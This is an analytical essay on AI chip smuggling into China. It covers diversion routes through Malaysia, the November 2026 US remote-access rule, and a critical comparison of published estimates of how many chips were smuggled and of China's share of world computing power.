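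Bloomberg took the serial numbers from Chinese documents. Reuters had reported days earlier that companies linked to Huang had used up to $270 million of computing equipment to secure financing, and that much of it was registered at the same data centre. Financing records are a promising source because lenders want to know exactly which machines they can seize if a borrower stops paying. Smugglers have less reason to lie to a bank than to customs, although a borrower might invent equipment to get a larger loan. Grunewald cites financing filings that describe the AI developer Moonshot as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, which Moonshot disputes.

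Gigabyte sold the system after the United States had banned Blackwell exports to China and Malaysia had introduced its permits, so the permit rule did not keep this machine out of Shanghai. Most earlier finds lacked evidence that the sale came after the rules tightened. In 2024, for example, Reuters reported that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted chips through resellers, but it could not tell whether the resellers had bought them before the rules tightened.

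### When smugglers change route

Displacement is the movement of a trade to another route, product or method when one is blocked. Suppose handling costs $30,000 per server on a smuggler's usual route and $50,000 on the next cheapest. If a crackdown raises the cost of the usual route to $100,000, the smuggler switches, and costs rise by $20,000 instead of $70,000. In the earlier break-even example, that $20,000 would raise the price of a server by only about 3%. Closing a route disrupts smuggling more when the alternatives are expensive or can carry few servers.

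*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Melissa Dell, 2015) compares Mexican towns where mayoral candidates from the PAN, the party leading the campaign against drug traffickers, narrowly won with towns where they narrowly lost. Narrow results are close to chance, so the two groups of towns should otherwise have been similar. Drug-related violence rose substantially after the narrow wins, apparently because rivals attacked traffickers whom the crackdowns had weakened.

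Dell then modelled the road network, assuming that traffickers take the cheapest path to the US border and that a PAN victory makes a town more expensive to cross. The model predicted which other towns would gain traffic, and when a town gained a predicted route, the value of drugs confiscated there rose by nearly a fifth. The increase came from an election elsewhere, but local officials could easily have attributed it to better policing or a growing drug trade.

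Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, simulated both groups in Central America. The traffickers choose routes by expected profit and risk, the interdiction forces go where they expect to seize most, and both learn from past results. The simulated trade spread to new places in response to interdiction, in patterns similar to those on record. The researchers argue that this spread is a natural consequence of interdiction, not a sign that it was done badly. The records used to test the model are incomplete and most detailed for places where people have looked, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

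Chip smugglers may find it harder than cocaine traffickers to switch routes. Traffickers can bring cocaine across a remote coast, but someone who orders thousands of servers must persuade a supplier that they have a use for them, which is difficult in a country with few data centres. New buyers should also be easier to spot than new cocaine routes, because a handful of companies make nearly all the servers. But a Chinese company doesn't need smuggled servers if it can use someone else's.

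### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

When a company imports a server into Malaysia and keeps it there, Malaysian customs record an ordinary purchase. A Chinese company can then rent the server, send it data over the network and download the finished model. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) points out that the chip never enters China although its computing power does. Neither country's customs office therefore has a shipment to China to record. At most, the rent is included in a broad total for trade in computer services.

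Sometimes people carry data to chips in another country. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives, intending to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Customs could have recorded at most the hard drives, which would not show how much computing was involved.

A gap in trade statistics can shrink because Chinese companies rent servers abroad instead of smuggling them. Suppose they use 400 smuggled servers and rent 600 abroad. If a crackdown cuts the smuggled servers to 100 and they rent 900, the gap falls by three-quarters, but they still use 1,000 servers.

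Until 16 November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent computing power on advanced chips abroad, provided that neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was aimed at companies that did this instead of obtaining the chips themselves. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres outside China that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also applies when a customer is based elsewhere but its ultimate parent is in Macau or one of those countries. Suppliers must investigate their customers, including any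 indirect Chinese ownership. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt.

The same rule created the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt only if the supplier reports the sale. This requirement covers servers in the five countries regardless of who uses them, while the limits on remote access apply to data centres anywhere, though news reports sometimes merge the two. The rule also tightens checks on chips that foreign companies design and have made abroad, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

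Both requirements began on the same day, so analysts will find it hard to separate their effects. Server exports to Malaysia could fall because smugglers have lost a source or because honest data centres have lost their Chinese tenants. If those tenants start buying smuggled servers, the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records could even widen, and an analyst who watched only the gap would think the controls had weakened. However, the licence applications and sales reports will give BIS information on buyers that customs records lack. The exemption for recommendation systems will be harder to check, since the same servers can also train a language model.

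### What a new route can mean

When investigators first find smuggled servers passing through a country, smugglers may have moved there under pressure, smuggling may have grown overall, or someone may only recently have started looking. The numbers below are invented, and in each row the public learns about the new route for the first time.

| Cause | Servers on the old route | Servers on the new route | Total reaching China |
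|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the old route | 100, then 40 | 0, then 50 | 100, then 90 |
| Growth in the trade | 100, then 100 | 0, then 50 | 100, then 150 |
| Better observation | 100, then 100 | 50, then 50 | 150, then 150 |

When a new route appears, the old route usually best shows why. If traffic there fell and smugglers' fees rose, enforcement pressure probably caused the shift. If both routes are busy, the trade has probably grown. Shipment dates also help, because investigators may discover a route in 2026 that has carried chips since 2023. This is partly the case with the shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

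Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. Such signs might reveal computing power that customs data miss. But they would not show which country the chips were in, so researchers could not use them to tell a smuggled server from one rented abroad.

Malaysia's rise probably reflects a shift in Chinese demand, data centre construction and better observation of shipments. Tom's Hardware dates the jump in Taiwanese shipments to December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its rules, which suggests that the rules pushed Chinese demand there. But AI companies were building data centres around the world at the time, and Tom's Hardware reports that those in Malaysia mainly serve Chinese clients, so many of the servers may have stayed. Observation also improved. Fortune (2025)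 reports that in March 2025, four months before the permit rule, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips.

The November rule should make the Malaysian route harder to use. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes a Chinese reseller that had advertised B300 servers located in Malaysia to buyers in Russia. On 19 November the company warned customers that, under the new rule, re-exporting GPUs held in Malaysia or Hong Kong might be illegal. The company may have been describing a real obstacle, or preparing customers for a higher price.

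BIS seems to expect smuggling to move to other countries, since the rule lets the Commerce Department add countries to the five and threatens consequences for those that tolerate evasion. One sign of this in 2027 would be server imports growing much faster than data centres' power supply in a country outside the five. If no such country appears and the price gap between China and the rest of the world stays wide, the rule has probably raised the cost of smuggling by more than the cost of rerouting through another country. If one does appear, its imports would still need the same checks as Malaysia's, because customers of the data centres that lost their Chinese tenants may be moving there lawfully.

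## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Most estimates of the total number of chips smuggled into China start from the sellers and cases that journalists and prosecutors have found, then multiply to account for the rest. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that figure to the end of 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimated 660,000 H100e for the same period.

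The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 780,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
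| Epoch AI, from alleged diversion | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Not given |

A 90% interval is the range that the researchers think has a 90% chance of containing the true number, if their assumptions are right.

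### Sellers multiplied by sales

Grunewald and Fist mainly model a trade in which many small sellers bring in chips through shell companies. The calculation is

chips per year = sellers × chips sold per seller per month × 12

The number of sellers and how many chips each sells per month are both unknown, so the estimate uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each number from a plausible range, multiplies the two and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result. The range for the number of sellers is 38 to 150, roughly half to double the 70 distributors that the Wall Street Journal found in 2024. The range for monthly sales per seller is 17 to 1,000 chips.

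The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips per seller per month, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year. Most of the gap between that and 140,000 probably comes from a second pathway, in which a few cloud companies in Southeast Asia buy in bulk and send part of their stock to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They thought it 75% likely that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, 20% likely that both pathways did, and 5% likely that the whole framework was wrong.

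The model's highest figure for the number of sellers is four times its lowest, compared with 59 times for sales per seller. Sales per seller therefore account for almost nine-tenths of the model's uncertainty, measured on a proportional scale, and have the least evidence behind them. Grunewald and Fist's own count from press reports implies average sales of about 200 chips per seller per year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would have sold 15,000 smuggled chips in 2024 instead of 140,000.

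The researchers had reasons to choose a higher estimate. Some reports described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and professional smugglers may avoid journalists. But the researchers also recognised that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, which would make the reported figures too high. No data show how far these two biases offset each other, so the median depends heavily on their judgement.

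Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for banned cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips. This total can't be compared directly with the model's estimate, because it is a stock on one date and the model estimates a flow over a year. Some listings were probably fake, as Grunewald and Fist acknowledge, and several brokers may have advertised the same servers, as brokers did with the B300 in 2026.

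Estimates from such models can change a lot, as earlier forecasts show. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) forecast that smugglers could bring in about 5,500 chips in 2025 if they tried to do so on a large scale, with a 95% interval from 150 to 200,000. Later that month CNAS (2023) estimated thousands to tens of thousands a year, and Fist and Grunewald gave a 50% chance of more than 12,500 in 2024. Their 2025 median for 2024 is eleven times as high. The main new information was a series of press investigations.

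Press coverage may also have influenced which smuggling pathway CNAS thought mattered. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird roughly estimated that cloud companies would move about 14,000 chips in 2025 and small shell companies about 1,500. By June 2025 reporters had written mostly about small sellers, who were the easiest part of the trade for them to find, and CNAS's model gave those sellers most of the weight. The two largest cases to become public since then, Supermicro and Megaspeed, each involve a single big buyer. This does not prove the weights wrong, because the model covers 2024 and much of the trade in those cases came later.

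### Adding another year

ChinaTalk adds CNAS's median for 2024 to a simulation for 2025 with a median of 312,000 H100e. It counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, arguing that smugglers would concentrate on the best chips. Epoch AI reads CNAS's model as including many weaker A100s and puts its 2024 figure at 103,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk also calculated the interval by adding, summing the low ends for the two years to get 193,500 and the high ends to get 1.345 million. This is right only if the errors in the two years are correlated, so that if smuggling in 2024 was at the top of its range, smuggling in 2025 was too. That is a reasonable assumption, because the second model resembles the first and probably has the same faults. Treating the errors as independent would have given a narrower interval.

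Before the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. The news raised it to 312,000, an increase of 30% from one case. (Epoch AI dates ChinaTalk's estimate to April 2025, but it must be from after the charges in March 2026.)

### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from 12 alleged cases. They range from a college student with six chips to Supermicro with about 80,000, and together they come to about 282,000 H100e. The calculation then makes two corrections. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of the reported quantity is accurate. Most smuggling probably never comes to light, so it divides by the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that authorities or journalists ever learn of:

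total = alleged quantity × accuracy / detection rate

Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together 89% of the list. Epoch AI treats both as uncertain and assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, and that Megaspeed diverted anywhere from none to all of its 50,000 missing chips. The table applies the same arithmetic to the full list, the list with both cases at the midpoints of those ranges, and the list without Megaspeed.

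| Detection rate | Every allegation in full (282,000 H100e) | Both large cases at midpoints (191,000) | No Megaspeed chips diverted (136,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 | 430,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 260,000 | 180,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 | 140,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate of diversion is 530,000 H100e, far below the 900,000 in the first column, mainly because of these case-by-case discounts. Applying the midpoints of the discounts lowers the 900,000 to about 610,000. Smaller discounts on other cases and the way the simulation combines skewed ranges presumably explain the remaining difference.

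With a detection rate of 25%, every H100e on the list adds 3.2 to the total, so an error in one large case more than triples in the estimate. The total would be about 790,000 H100e if Megaspeed diverted all 50,000 missing chips and about 430,000 if it diverted none. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips, which, if correct, would remove a large part of the estimate.

### The detection rate

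The detection rate affects the diversion model's result more than any other input. Epoch AI gives a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in its main text, but a median of 24.5% and an interval of 10% to 60% in a footnote. The footnote is probably closer to what the model uses, since 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%, while the geometric mean of 10% and 80% is 28%. The difference matters most for the lower end of the smuggling estimate.

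No one has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI took into account estimates that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud are detected, and considers these crimes more similar to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is. Investigators can uncover years of sales from one server smuggler's paperwork, as in the Supermicro case, but they learn little about earlier shipments from a seized load of cocaine. The share of chip smuggling detected should therefore be well above the share of chips that customs officers stop.

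The comparison with fraud has weaknesses too. Tax authorities receive a return from each taxpayer and can audit a random sample to estimate how much evasion they normally miss. Nobody can do this with server buyers in Malaysia or Thailand, many of whom American investigators cannot reach. Grunewald and Fist report that a single US export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

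A detection rate can refer to cases or quantities, and Epoch AI doesn't specify which its fraud figures measure. Suppose there are ten smuggling schemes, one with 100,000 chips and nine with 10,000 each. If investigators find only the largest, they have detected 10% of the schemes but 53% of the chips. Dividing 100,000 by 10% would give an estimate of one million chips, but the true total is 190,000. If investigators are more likely to find large schemes, a rate based on cases will be too low and the resulting estimate too high.

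A fixed detection rate also raises the estimate whenever prosecutors uncover a scheme. The scheme's chips move from undetected to detected, which leaves the true total unchanged, but the formula adds 3.2 times the size of the scheme to the estimated total. A higher estimate might be justified if the scheme is larger than anyone expected, but the discovery might equally be a reason to raise the detection rate and leave the total unchanged.

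According to Grunewald, two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about half of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for all smuggling through 2025. It is unclear how many of these chips were also among Megaspeed's purchases, or when they were shipped. If analysts added them all to the list and kept the detection rate at 25%, two people's accounts would more than double the estimate.

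### Two estimates from overlapping evidence

Epoch AI's second estimate is based on the resale market inside China. Like CNAS, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, but it also allows for good and bad years that affect all sellers at once, and for sellers handling more chips between April and July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20. It then scales the result up to include chips that never pass through dealers, which it puts at about 18%. The median is 700,000 H100e.

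Every chip diverted from a legal buyer also has to reach a user in China, so the diversion and resale estimates should roughly match. Epoch AI notes that they overlap substantially, but the intervals are so wide that overlap was almost inevitable. The top of the range is nine times the bottom for diversion and ten times the bottom for resale. The intervals would still have overlapped if the resale median had been anywhere from about 55,000 to 4.9 million H100e, with a range of the same proportions.

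The estimates also share some of their evidence. Five cases appear on both of Epoch AI's lists, and three of them are the orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips that led Grunewald and Fist to raise their estimate of sales per seller. Other sources rely on the same few articles. When Gregory Allen told a congressional committee in 2025 that large-scale smuggling was under way, he relied partly on a 2024 investigation by The Information, which had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks. Grunewald and Fist use the same investigation for the order of 2,400 chips. Someone who read CNAS, Epoch AI and the testimony might therefore think that three independent sources had confirmed claims that rest largely on one set of interviews.

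The five shared cases have little effect on the diversion estimate because they add up to about 9,000 H100e, or 3% of the alleged quantity. Most of the list comes from the Supermicro indictment and Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, neither of which was used in CNAS's model. The resale estimates depend more heavily on one another. ChinaTalk added its 2025 figure to CNAS's median, and Epoch AI says CNAS's model strongly inspired its own. All three could be wrong in the same direction if dealers exaggerated their sales to reporters.

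Dependence between the two models also affects how wide the combined interval should be. Epoch AI averages random draws from the models, with more weight on diversion, to get its combined estimate. Suppose two hypothetical models each give equal chances to 300,000, 500,000 and 1 million chips, so both have a median of 500,000. Averaging independent draws from them with equal weight raises the median to 650,000 and reduces the chance of each extreme from one in three to one in nine.

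Epoch AI's combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure than to the diversion figure, even though diversion has more weight. Independent draws from the two models, weighted 60 to 40 towards diversion, would give roughly the published result. If the models' errors were perfectly correlated, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and an interval from about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The actual correlation is probably between these cases, so the published interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is likely too narrow. Epoch AI is "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its diversion model alone implies about a one in five chance that it does not.

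### Using the overlap to count hidden cases

When two lists of the same hidden population overlap, statisticians can sometimes use the overlap to estimate how many members neither list contains. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Suppose biologists catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500. In general,

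total = n₁ × n₂ / overlap

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists. The formula works if every fish has the same chance of being in either catch, and if being in the first does not make a fish more or less likely to be in the second.

Epoch AI does not use this method, but it can be tried on Epoch's lists. The diversion list has 12 cases, the resale list has six entries with chip counts, and five cases are on both. Multiplying the two list sizes and dividing by the overlap gives 12 × 6 / 5, or about 14 cases in total. The lists already contain 13 different cases, so only one smuggling scheme would remain undiscovered. The estimate is far too low, given that the Wall Street Journal alone found more than 70 distributors in 2024.

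The formula gives too low a number because the same articles supplied both lists. When the broker William told a reporter about his $120 million order, his case went on both the diversion list and the resale list. Suppose there are 100 smugglers but only 15 would ever talk to a journalist. If one list contains ten of the 15 and the other nine, they will share about six, and the formula gives 10 × 9 / 6 = 15, which leaves out the 85 who would never talk.

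The formula can also give far too high a total. This happens if prosecutors mainly find large schemes and journalists mainly find small dealers, because the lists will then rarely overlap. The total also depends on which entries are treated as the same case. The sixth resale entry is the Financial Times' report of over $1 billion in chips sold in mid-2025, and Epoch AI notes that some of them may have come from the Supermicro scheme. Treating the two as the same case raises the overlap to six and lowers the total to 12, which would mean that every case has already been found. Even a correct number of cases would be a poor guide to the number of chips, since one case on the list involves 80,000 chips and another involves six.

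Researchers have had the same problems when counting victims of modern slavery. In 2014 the British Home Office published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in the United Kingdom. Its chief scientific adviser, Bernard Silverman, had calculated it from the overlaps between lists kept by police, charities and other bodies. The statistician John Whitehead and colleagues later argued that such estimates are unreliable. For example, organisations that help victims refer them to one another, so being on one list makes a person more likely to be on another. A statistical model can allow for some of this dependence when there are several lists, but with only two, as for chips, there is no way to tell whether a large overlap comes from dependence or from a small population.

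### Chips missing from the world's data centres

SemiAnalysis relies much less on interviews with dealers. It compares shipments from chip-making countries with the data centres and installed chips reported outside China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that shipments have consistently been much larger, and concludes that many of the missing chips went to China.

The 1.5 gigawatts is hard to compare with the other estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it into as many as 1.5 million chips by assuming one kilowatt each. A whole server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and one with eight B200s about 14, so 1.5 gigawatts would power 860,000 to 1.2 million chips before cooling. That is 1.2 million H100e if all were H100s, or about 2.1 million if all were B200s, which ChinaTalk counts as 2.5 H100e each.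 Both figures would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling, but they are probably still well above Epoch AI's median, partly because they include most of 2026.

An estimate made by subtracting one large total from another is sensitive to small errors in either. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. If analysts overlooked 5% of those chips because they were in warehouses or unannounced data centres, a million H100e would appear to be missing even without any smuggling. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed model to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check how large such errors are.

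Nanos and colleagues also cite public trade data, in which China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. As with the Malaysia gap, much of the difference arises because China records goods by origin. But the Taiwan gap can include servers made in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia, which Juniewicz's comparison would miss. Servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many were AI servers.

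They estimate that the trade visible in public statistics was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. If all of it were AI servers that went to China, at $400,000 each, that would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. This is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips for 2025, which is based on different evidence. But it does not confirm the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, which is several times larger and depends mostly on data that SemiAnalysis has not published.

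### Hundreds of thousands, but in which year?

Rejecting much of Epoch AI's list still leaves a substantial estimate. If only the $510 million worth of Supermicro servers named in the indictment reached China, and none of Megaspeed's chips did, the remaining cases would total about 59,000 H100e. With the same 80% accuracy, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 25% and 80,000 at 60%. A total in the hundreds of thousands is therefore most likely, and one in the high tens of thousands is possible. The total could be as low as a few thousand, as Grunewald and Aird forecast for 2025, only if most of the indictment were false.

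Nvidia has described smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power. That is small beside Nvidia's sales but could be a large addition for Chinese developers.

The models are much less useful for comparing one year with another. Epoch AI's medians are 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, but the intervals overlap widely, from 64,000 to 419,000 and from 189,000 to 1.3 million. The number of chips rises by only two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The rest of the threefold increase comes from assuming that about half the chips in 2025 were Blackwells, which each count as more H100e. This is plausible, because the Financial Times found the B200 widely available and the Supermicro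 indictment describes B200 shipments, but few sources report the mix of chip models in any detail.

Epoch AI widened its range for the number of sellers from 38–150 to 20–200 because there was too little reporting in 2025 to tell whether the market had grown or shrunk. It estimated the quarterly figures for 2024 by dividing its annual total in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, which puts 18% of the chips in the first quarter and 33% in the last. The steady rise in these figures through 2024 therefore reflects Nvidia's output and cannot be used to tell whether a new rule or an arrest had any effect on smuggling.

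CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have not published estimates for 2026, when American prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder and B300 prices rose about fivefold. Repeating Epoch AI's method for 2026 would not necessarily show whether enforcement worked. More prosecutions would add cases of alleged diversion and raise the half of the estimate based on them. If dealers took down their advertisements out of fear, reporters would count fewer sellers and the half based on resale would fall, even if the dealers kept selling to existing customers.

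## China's total computing power as a check

China's computing power comes from smuggled chips, legal imports, Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The total is closer to what Washington is trying to limit than black market prices, seizures or diversion routes are, although researchers have to estimate most of it too.

### Adding up the sources

ChinaTalk estimates each source separately. The table compares its median estimates, mostly for the end of 2025, with the figures implied by Epoch AI's smuggling report.

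| Source | ChinaTalk | ChinaTalk's 90% interval | Implied by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 H100e | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.1 to 1.3 million, with Chinese-made chips |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 H100e | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Included above |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 660,000 H100e |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million H100e | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Not counted |
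| Total | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e |

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. It also says the 282,000 H100e in its list of alleged cases equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100e to that legal and domestic supply gives a total of about 1.8 million.

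Remote access explains almost all of the difference from ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e. Without it, ChinaTalk's total is also 1.8 million. Epoch AI's figure for smuggling is about 208,000 H100e higher, but ChinaTalk nearly offsets this by including about 204,000 H100e from nine Chinese chip designers smaller than Huawei, the only Chinese designer that Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks. The calculations below use 2 million H100e for the chips inside China, which is ChinaTalk's legal and Chinese-made chips plus Epoch AI's smuggled ones.

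ChinaTalk adds up the low ends and the high ends, as it did for the two years of smuggling, but here the interval is probably too wide, because an error in the smuggling estimate does not make an error in the estimate of Huawei's output more likely. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, the interval narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

Two other figures offer a rough check. A companion article on ChinaTalk worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and run China's models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing, but their ranges are so wide that the close agreement is partly luck. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic,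 so the official figure may equal about 1.6 million H100s. The reader did not specify the type of arithmetic, and a different type would change the result.

Remote access is the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk estimated it from known projects, mainly a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and then scaled up for undiscovered ones. Chinese companies seem able to use these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and Chinese engineers have reportedly flown to Malaysia with their data to train models there.

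### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate uses customs records and Chinese production data. Customs records are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

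Other estimates of China's share run from 5% to 18%, mostly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | Period | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | End of 2025 | 8% to 9% |
| Computing power located in China (Epoch AI, customs data) | Since 2022 | About 10% |
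| Computing power in China or rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | End of 2025 | About 14% |
| Number of chips, whatever their power (何) | Since 2022 | About 18% |

The 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which also found that the share had fallen over time. The gap between 18% of chips and 10% of computing power means the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Counting only chips would miss that effect of the controls.

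*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a share based on location does not show who uses the chips. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China, so some of America's 72% may serve Chinese users. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for AI clusters in China as lower bounds because so little information is public.

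These choices probably explain most of the spread in the ratios people cite in policy debates. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at about seven to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which counts everything available to Chinese firms, starts from six to one.

### What China might have bought without the controls

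China might have had a small share of the world's computing power even without the controls, so a small share does not prove that they work. One way to estimate what China would have had is to assume that it would have kept buying the same share of Nvidia's chips as before. Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2022 attributed about 26% of revenue to China, including Hong Kong. That figure includes gaming cards and is based on billing location, so it is only a rough guide to China's share of AI chips.

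The next step is to estimate how many chips Chinese companies could have bought. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide, Google holds almost 4 million as its own TPU processors, which have not reached China, and Huawei made about 700,000. Subtracting these leaves roughly 15 million H100e. This is a slight overestimate because it includes chips that Amazon designs for its own data centres.

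How much computing power China would have had without the controls also depends on Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia had 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Without them, Chinese chips might therefore have kept about 10% of the market, or Beijing might have pushed companies to make as many chips as they actually did. The table shows both scenarios.

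| China's share of the 15 million | Foreign chips bought | Total if Chinese chips had kept 10% of the market | Actual 2 million, compared with that | Total if Chinese companies had made as many chips as they did | Actual 2 million, compared with that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.7 million | 20% more | 2.4 million | 17% less |
| 15% | 2.3 million | 2.5 million | 20% less | 3.2 million | 37% less |
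| 20% | 3.0 million | 3.3 million | 40% less | 3.9 million | 49% less |
| 26% | 3.9 million | 4.3 million | 54% less | 4.8 million | 58% less |

The controls reduced the stock of chips in China if China would otherwise have bought more than about 12% of the chips on sale. The threshold falls to about 7% if Chinese chipmakers would have produced as much without the controls. Both thresholds are well below 26%, but China's share would probably have fallen even without controls, because American companies increased their spending so fast. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025, and gives limited capital as one reason Chinese developers lack computing power.

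AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. A quarter of America's 72% is 18%, which is between the second and third rows. The true share might have been higher, since some Chinese companies presumably spent less because they could not buy the chips they wanted.

The same project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If their budgets were fixed, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1 on the demand curve used earlier, they would have bought 1.6 times as much without the controls, or 3.2 million H100e. The total would have been 2.5 million with an elasticity of 0.5 and 5.1 million with an elasticity of 2. The price method therefore gives roughly the same range as the market-share method, though both rely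 on weak inputs.

These calculations also treat the world's supply of chips as fixed. That is reasonable for 2026, when chip production limited how fast companies could build data centres (CNAS, 2026), so a chip sold to China would have been one fewer for someone else. In years when Nvidia could have made more chips, Chinese orders would have added to the world total, and the loss to China from the controls would be somewhat larger.

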